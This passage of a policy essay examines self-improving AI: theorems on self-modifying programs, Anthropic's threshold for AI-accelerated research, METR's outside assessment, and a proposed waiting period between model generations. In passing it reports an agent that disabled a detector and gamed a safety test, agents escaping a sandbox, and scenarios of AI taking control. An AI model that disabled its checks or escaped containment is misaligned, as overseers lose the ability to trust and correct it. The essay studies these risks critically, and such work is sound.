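The choice of evaluator and modifier is a more serious problem. By the paper's definitions, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its next version. If the modifier returns the program unchanged, the program will never change. A program could also keep a safety rule for ever if its modifier never altered the rule, the evaluator or the modifier itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a stricter evaluator limits the changes a program actually makes, but maintain that it does not limit what the program could reach in principle. That is true only if something can first install the permissive evaluator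 and the modifier that the proof needs. The theorem therefore shows that this architecture has no permanently protected region, but not that every program built on it can escape its own rules.

"In principle" also allows for an enormous amount of time. Working through all texts of 1,000 characters, with 256 possible characters, would take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ steps, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds in its main experiments. But language models do not search blindly, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled a detector in two modifications. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem is that internal rules are at risk in practice. Nobody can show that a language model modifying a program will never propose removing a safeguard, but the STOP experiment measured how often one did.

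*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can approve every real improvement and reject everything else if the candidates can refer to the program that judges them. A candidate could compute the judge's decision about it, then perform badly if approved and well if rejected. A gate can still be safe without approving every improvement. The Infinity Machine's kernel checks only whether protected files have changed, which a computer can always determine, though this rule may reject some useful edits.

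Zhang, Yuan and Zhang then argue that human and institutional oversight is currently the only natural outside boundary. Their mathematics does not establish this, and their corollary allows the boundary to be hardware or a separate program. People are still needed for decisions that such a program cannot make, such as whether a surprising gain is real. An outside boundary can also fail, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its agents escaped a sandbox.

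### Clune's case for building them

Clune, one of the senior researchers on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that he takes the risks extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them, and he gives three reasons for continuing.

His first argument is that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. He expects superintelligent AI to help cure diseases, create abundance, protect the environment and provide nearly free personal education. His second is that people will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. His third is that the same methods can make AI safer. He and colleagues have used automated search to find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which developers can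 then try to correct.

The benefits Clune lists would come from highly capable AI, but he does not show that they require AI to improve itself, or to do so quickly. A slower route with more human control might bring many of the same benefits later. The delay would do harm, since people are dying now of diseases that such systems might cure. Weighing that harm against the risk requires an estimate of how much danger the faster route adds, which Clune does not give.

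His argument from inevitability is weaker. Each developer can use it to justify continuing, and together their decisions help produce the outcome they called inevitable. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down suggests that the race depends at least partly on what developers expect of one another. The argument is stronger where developers can't agree to slow down, but even then it supports careful work on safety more than it supports making systems more capable.

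The third reason has some experimental support. Zelikman and colleagues similarly argued for studying these problems in simplified settings before more powerful models reach real-world use. Publishing the Darwin Gödel Machine's failures gave other researchers a concrete example to design against. But the same experiment also shows how this approach can go wrong. When the developers directed the system at a safety problem, the agent with the best safety score had disabled the test.

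Clune says his company will prioritise safety and expand that work as the technology becomes more powerful. His essay does not name a level of capability, a rate of improvement or a test result that would make the company stop.

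## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research and METR's test of it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. One of its thresholds calls for a response if AI itself doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Five days earlier, an outside evaluator had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

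### What counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this. The second is for the pace of progress to double, which the policy defines as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at a baseline rate.

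The policy attaches several conditions to the doubling:

- Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines: what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.
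- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

The policy allows forecasts because a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced the models.

Doubling the pace of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is spent on training runs that AI cannot shorten, and the other half on researchers' work. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original, and progress is only about 1.85 times as fast. In this example, even infinitely fast researchers would at most double the pace.

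The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a comparable pair of thresholds. One is for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other is for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that does AI research, at a similar cost. The framework gives no figure for "substantially", so Anthropic's threshold is easier to test from outside.

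### What Anthropic has to do once it crosses

The threshold measures the pace of research without capping it, so Anthropic may continue at twice the old pace, or faster, while it carries out a set of plans that Zinner describes. The main plan is to reach a state the policy calls "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Anthropic would also do ambitious security research and test its models systematically for misaligned goals. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

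Anthropic lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Earlier versions of the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as a pledge to pause development if the capabilities of Anthropic's models exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The company instead publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" with goals that it grades itself against.

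Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said it had hoped its thresholds would create more consensus about risks. It had planned to apply the safeguards itself when it reached a threshold, and to use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.

Kaplan argues that if one company stops and the others continue, the most dangerous systems may simply come from somewhere else. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and Tech Trenches accepts it. But the old pledge settled Anthropic's response in advance, and now the company has to choose one when it crosses the threshold, which is when a pause would hurt it most. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that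 the core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company is therefore promising investors the same acceleration that triggers its safety plans.

Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a 2 November filing that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of leading models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The company was considering a change to the policy to keep people in charge of development. The policy's response to a doubling in pace is separate from the company's 14-day waiting period, which applies at any pace.

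### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The blog thezvi reproduces METR's list of what its researchers could see. It included:

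- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training compute and of improvements in the efficiency of training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- forecasts of how a future model would perform
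- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The public part of the analysis uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR placed Anthropic's models on a timeline, including unreleased ones, which it dated by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date, a ratio of 1.9 would mean they rose by 19 points a year afterward.

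METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model (a system card is the document on testing and risks that a developer issues with a model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

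METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also suggested that AI was responsible, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of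 the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and the published evidence for it is thin. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

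In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

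METR also looked for bottlenecks, since the policy requires judging whether the trend is likely to bring still greater acceleration. It found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

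### Is 1.9 a doubling?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the index cannot show whether the pace has doubled. Treating the interval as a probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

Even that interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. An index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Under different assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez says that almost every version of the analysis showed progress about twice as fast, which makes the result sound more robust than that range suggests.

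The verdict also depends on what Anthropic counts. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the speed-up is 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that speed-up, AI contributed 0.72 and everything else contributed 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18.

| What is counted | Result at a pace of 1.9 | Pace needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The whole speed-up, against the old pace | 1.90 | 2.00 |
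| Only AI's part of the speed-up, against the old pace | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| Today's pace, against the expected pace without AI | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.61 | 2.67 |

At a pace of 2.1, Anthropic would have doubled its progress if it counted the whole speed-up, but not under either of the other two methods. METR's interval includes the pace required by each of the three methods.

The wording of the policy supports more than one of these readings. It requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests counting the whole speed-up. But one of its baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which suggests the strictest calculation in the table. The other baseline is the fastest sustained progress without AI. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, in which case doubling the average of those years would not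 double the best of them.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic had found the question difficult long before METR's study. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, an earlier threshold for automated research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found weaknesses in the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The report's argument also left out the possibility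 that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

By August, the dispute was over the size of the acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report put it at "less than a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called exceeding 2 "plausible". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5 per cent below 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about 2" would have been more informative to the public.

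METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its larger study, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But the review considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

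Determining how much of the speed-up AI had caused was a separate difficulty. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, although it believed that its models had become key to sustaining the faster trend. If that is right, the same pace of progress could have fallen short of the threshold in 2025 and met it in 2026, because by then AI was responsible for enough of that progress.

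Public estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card gave at least 1.5, and later the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7 and METR gave 1.9. Over the same weeks, Anthropic was revising the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner compared the three versions.

Anthropic warned in its original filing of 26 October that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It announced in a second amendment the next day that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall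 rate of progress".

The two November documents are compatible, as Zinner notes. The system card assesses one model, while the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that, on her reading of her colleagues' report, the threshold appeared to have been crossed. She based this on METR's estimate of the present, not on a forecast.

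Deciding based on expectations is the cautious choice, particularly for a company that admits it noticed an acceleration too late, but it makes the decision very hard to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by when. It reported the determination in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

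### Doubts about the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord offers another explanation for the index, and Rodriguez considers it the strongest objection she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. At that pace, none of the calculations in the table above gives a doubling.

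Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the only part of METR's case that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also says that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it. Some public evidence does support METR's conclusion. The scores of the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who analyzed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, was convinced by what he found.

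Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR accepts that catching up could explain the difference, but suggests that Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models were.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that benchmarks reveal much about research. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from two companies on the tasks their researchers actually give to AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from capability indexes were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

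That gap does not by itself contradict METR, because it concerns the level AI has reached, while METR measured how fast it improved. A model that went from 4-minute to 16-minute tasks in a year would have improved quickly but still be far behind the forecasts. Naam's stronger evidence is that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If Anthropic's research tasks followed the same pattern, a doubling on the AECI would overstate its progress in research.

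But the data come from OpenAI and Google, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. METR confined its conclusion to well-specified tasks at Anthropic. It says it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index focuses on checkable work, or underestimated it because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Scores on mathematics tests, for instance, have not accelerated much, even as models have helped solve problems that had been open for decades.

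Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and spending covers much more, including staff and experiments. The economists' analysis does not determine AI's share of the speed-up. If that share were half instead of 80 per cent, the pace without AI would have been 1.45, and AI would have made Anthropic only 1.9 ÷ 1.45 = 1.31 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

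Eryk Salvaggio's question about what the "self" in self-improvement refers to also applies here. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were only beginning to appear. On that account, the "self" is a company whose employees have better tools. A doubling of the pace of research meets the threshold whether people or machines direct the work, and either way there is less time to check each new model. Salvaggio's question does matter for the other way to meet the threshold, in which a model replaces the researchers.

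### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic committed to one of his proposals, embedding outside evaluators in the company, without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this commitment. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will take the remaining steps only if the whole industry does.

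METR's study began before this commitment and was separate from it, as Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the study "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", though it is also the best available example of what can go wrong with evaluators.

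Anthropic's terms varied between pieces of work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. For the study of acceleration, METR had access to far more, including the data and interviews described above, and controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

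METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

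McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to hide the most compelling evidence while telling the world that AI will soon double its pace. He argues that OpenAI has set a higher standard of openness, and that AI companies should compete to publish what people need to judge for themselves. thezvi prefers a redacted report to none, but suggests that the United States Congress subpoena the full version.

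The subpoena proposal shows the limits of McCandlish's defence. A description of exactly which methods made research faster could help a competitor, which is a good reason not to publish it but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a public authority or a second evaluator that would keep it confidential. Commercial sensitivity is even weaker as a safety argument, since it would justify hiding almost anything about how a company builds its products.

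The redactions matter most for Anthropic's determination of 10 November, which it based partly on what it expected from future models. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the evidence it could not communicate. Outsiders can debate the index, whose results are public, but without the forecasts they cannot tell whether Anthropic declared the threshold met too early, too late or at the right time.

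Evaluators also depend on the company they are evaluating. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic invited METR and could decline its requests. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors do not need an invitation and can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can only publish its findings, unless audit laws give evaluators stronger powers.

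METR's finding that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold became public on 5 November, 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

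## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Anthropic's threshold measures how fast its research is moving but does not slow it down. On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the company told investors it had met the threshold, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

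Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait by law for the whole industry. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a "qualified agency" could extend it substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks them as far too weak.

In the passage on the legal waiting period, Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to full RSI, which he says no company should attempt. A law has to draw a line somewhere in between, and a waiting period does this by limiting how soon the newest model may start on the research. It doesn't limit how much of the research AI may do.

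In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His aim, set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is to slow the growth of capabilities enough for work on preventing risks to keep up.

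According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is slightly off. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each round of fission triggers fewer fissions in the next. A waiting period spaces the rounds of model development further apart without making each round smaller.

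### Why the spacing matters

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this spacing the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once around the loop in which one AI system improves the next. Suppose the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes 30 per cent less time than the one before. The second takes 63 days, the tenth less than four days, and the twentieth about two and a half hours. Together, they take

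90 + 90(0.7) + 90(0.7)² + … = 90/(1 − 0.7) = 300 days.

The model therefore predicts an unlimited number of generations within 300 days. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and each doubling lets them work twice as fast on the next, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

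*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that when improvement comes in separate steps, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Any minimum generation time, however short, breaks the first condition.

A waiting period sets such a minimum. The table shows the example under three different waiting periods, assuming each generation takes its usual time plus the wait.

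| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Generations in the first year | Generations in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit, by day 300 | |
| 14 days | 26 | 6 | 24 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at first, since it lengthens a 90-day generation by only 16 per cent. It matters more as generations get shorter, but by then a new model can arrive about every two weeks. People would have to examine 24 successive models in the second year, compared with three under a 90-day wait.

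A waiting period that rules out infinite capability can still allow very fast growth. Suppose a system with capability A adds A² to its capability in each generation. Starting from 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four generations. A 90-day wait would allow all four within a year, and the fifth would take the system past three million. These units are invented, but a waiting period limits only the number of steps, not their size. It may even encourage larger steps, because a company that can take only four a year has reason to make each one as large as possible.

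### What the example leaves out

In practice, generation times would probably stop shrinking even without a rule, because a new model takes time to train. According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. A waiting period would therefore help by raising a minimum that already exists. If training and testing always took at least 30 days, a company could complete at most about 12 generations a year with no wait, eight with a 14-day wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait.

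Computing power may also be a bottleneck. If each model needs more of it than the last, generations could take longer even as the AI researchers improve. Good ideas may also get harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60 per cent probability that progress would accelerate once AI can automate AI research. It also estimates that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. These figures are partly guesswork. If they are roughly right, software would eventually reach its limits, but only after making many years' worth of progress in a much shorter time.

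The most important omission is that while a new model waits, its predecessor can go on designing experiments, preparing data and writing code for the next model. In the extreme case, the predecessor does this work as well as the new model would have. The wait then causes no delay until generations take less than 14 days, and the example gives 13 generations in the first year instead of six.

The limit of 26 a year also applies only to a chain in which each model helps to build the next. A company could train many more than 26 models a year with help from an older one. This is a limited loophole, because the runaway process depends on each improvement feeding into the next, but the company would still have more new models to check.

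### A general condition for runaway growth

Nobody knows whether each generation would really take 30 per cent less time. That depends on how strongly greater capability speeds up research. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for a condition that developers could test. Let I be a system's capability and İ the rate at which it rises. If, at every level from the starting point upwards,

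İ ≥ a·I^p, with a > 0 and p > 1,

then capability becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

If the rate of improvement never exceeds a·I^p, where I is capability and p is at most 1, capability can grow without limit but never becomes infinite in a finite time. The exponent p is roughly the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. An exponent of 1 produces exponential growth. With I(0) = 1 and a = 1 per year, an exponent of 2 produces infinite capability within one year, 1.5 within two years and 1.1 within ten.

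Several kinds of feedback contribute to p. A more capable system may find better algorithms, but it may also earn money for more chips or help to gather more data. Jafari and colleagues add these effects together, so none of them has to exceed 1 alone. They also show how limits on electrical power, cooling, memory and data transfer could prevent runaway growth. In their model,

İ ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t),

where φ(t) is the most useful processing that the hardware can support, and Φ(I) is how much capability the system gains from each unit of it. A power cap limits φ. It guarantees safety from runaway growth only if Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to capability, and whether that is true is much of what people disagree about.

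Several of the condition's assumptions make it hard to use, including the assumption that improvement is continuous. Jafari and colleagues derive their equation by letting the gap between updates shrink to zero, which a waiting period forbids. With a fixed minimum gap, no finite value of p makes capability infinite in a finite time. The exponent may help show whether generations are likely to speed up, but a legislator cannot use it to choose between a 14-day and a 90-day waiting period.

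The measure of capability is a more serious weakness. Jafari and colleagues maintain that p does not depend on how the score is scaled, but moving the zero point changes it. If a model scores 100 and is improving exponentially, p = 1. Adding 100 points to every score changes nothing about the model, but p at that moment becomes 2. The score that the paper recommends is zero at whatever reference date the testers choose. It also cannot become infinite, because it records how close a model's errors have come to a fixed minimum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a related example from chess. Computer players have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating an opponent.

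Even a reliable value of p would describe only the capability levels that AI systems have already reached, and the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every higher level as well. A low exponent this year therefore would not show that next year's model was safe, though a rising exponent would give a developer good reason to slow down and investigate.

### What the rule must define

Applying the rule requires deciding which models have to wait. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". If this means the best model anywhere, a company that trails its rivals never has to wait, even when its new model is far better than its last. If it means the company's own best model, any developer that improves on its own best model has to wait. The proposed law would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", which needs a numerical threshold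 and an agreed test. Without them, a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones. It could also improve the harness around an older model and gain much of the benefit without training a new one.

The next difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. Anthropic's wording depends on the aim of the work, but the same work can have more than one use. Copies of Claude were doing safety research when they studied how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one, but a good solution would also help developers train more capable models. A new model might write training data, grade its predecessor's answers or repair the software that runs experiments. Since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, the company would have to distinguish daily between work on its products and work on its research systems.

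The 14-day waiting period starts when training ends, so it does not clearly cover partly trained versions of a model, which developers can use before then. Companies also test new models before giving them to all their staff. If those tests normally take two weeks, the rule may not delay Anthropic at all. If the period started when most employees gained access, Anthropic would be less able to count time it was going to spend on testing anyway.

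Checking compliance is the easiest part in principle. Anthropic currently decides whether it has followed its own rule, but an outside evaluator working inside the company could inspect records of which model each research agent used, and these would show most violations. However, thezvi reports that AI companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

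Finally, someone must be able to extend the wait. Anthropic can lengthen its own, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment that may grow, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposed law, an agency would decide whether to extend it. In both cases the wait ends on a set date, whether or not the model has passed a test, so a worrying result matters only if someone finds it in time and has the authority to act. METR needed 11 weeks to study the pace of Anthropic's research. That study didn't test a single model, but it suggests that outsiders could do much more in 60 to 90 days than in 14.

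### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic also announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. That delay of at least six weeks is longer than a single 14-day wait. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

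Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so this delay, unlike the waiting period, depends on a result as well as a date. But the company will judge the result itself, and being "satisfied" is not a measurable standard. A list of tests that the next model's security had to pass would let an outside evaluator check whether the company had kept its word.

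There is some evidence of how Anthropic is using the time. Constantin reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Moving senior researchers is stronger evidence, because it takes them away from the work the company is supposed to be slowing.

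Freedom Bunker points out that the delay was not entirely new, since Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed in late October that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. One critic on social media accused Amodei of missing a deadline and calling it restraint. The prospectus undercuts any claim that the delay began with the November essay, but it also shows that Anthropic had given security as the reason a month earlier. Neither document shows whether the run would otherwise have been ready in November.

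Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic can still do research during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use any better methods its staff and existing models have found in the meantime. The delay may also postpone the first serious test of the 14-day rule, since the next generation of models will finish training later.

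### Is the wait long enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is so short that he struggles to find words for it. He supposes that after six more generations Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from improving itself and taking control. Even if no progress happened during the waits, they would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Waits of 60 days would delay it by about a year, and waits of 90 days by about 18 months. Häggström warns that the actual number of generations may be far lower than six.

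Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. That is a reasonable defence of a first experiment, particularly if the company learns which tasks people try to exempt and what its records fail to show. It does not answer Häggström's charge that Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days but has adopted 14. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the gap to the pressure that investors and competition put on AI companies. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

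Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, calls even the longer waiting periods proposed for law "too fast" (Common Dreams, 2026). He says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His point holds as long as generations take longer than the wait, because developers can then speed up a great deal before the limit becomes the main constraint. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence outright.

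A 90-day wait is enough only if people can find and fix dangerous behaviour before it ends. If they can't yet detect such behaviour, a longer wait only postpones the problem, unless the agency can extend the wait until they can detect it.

### Rivals, incumbents and regulators

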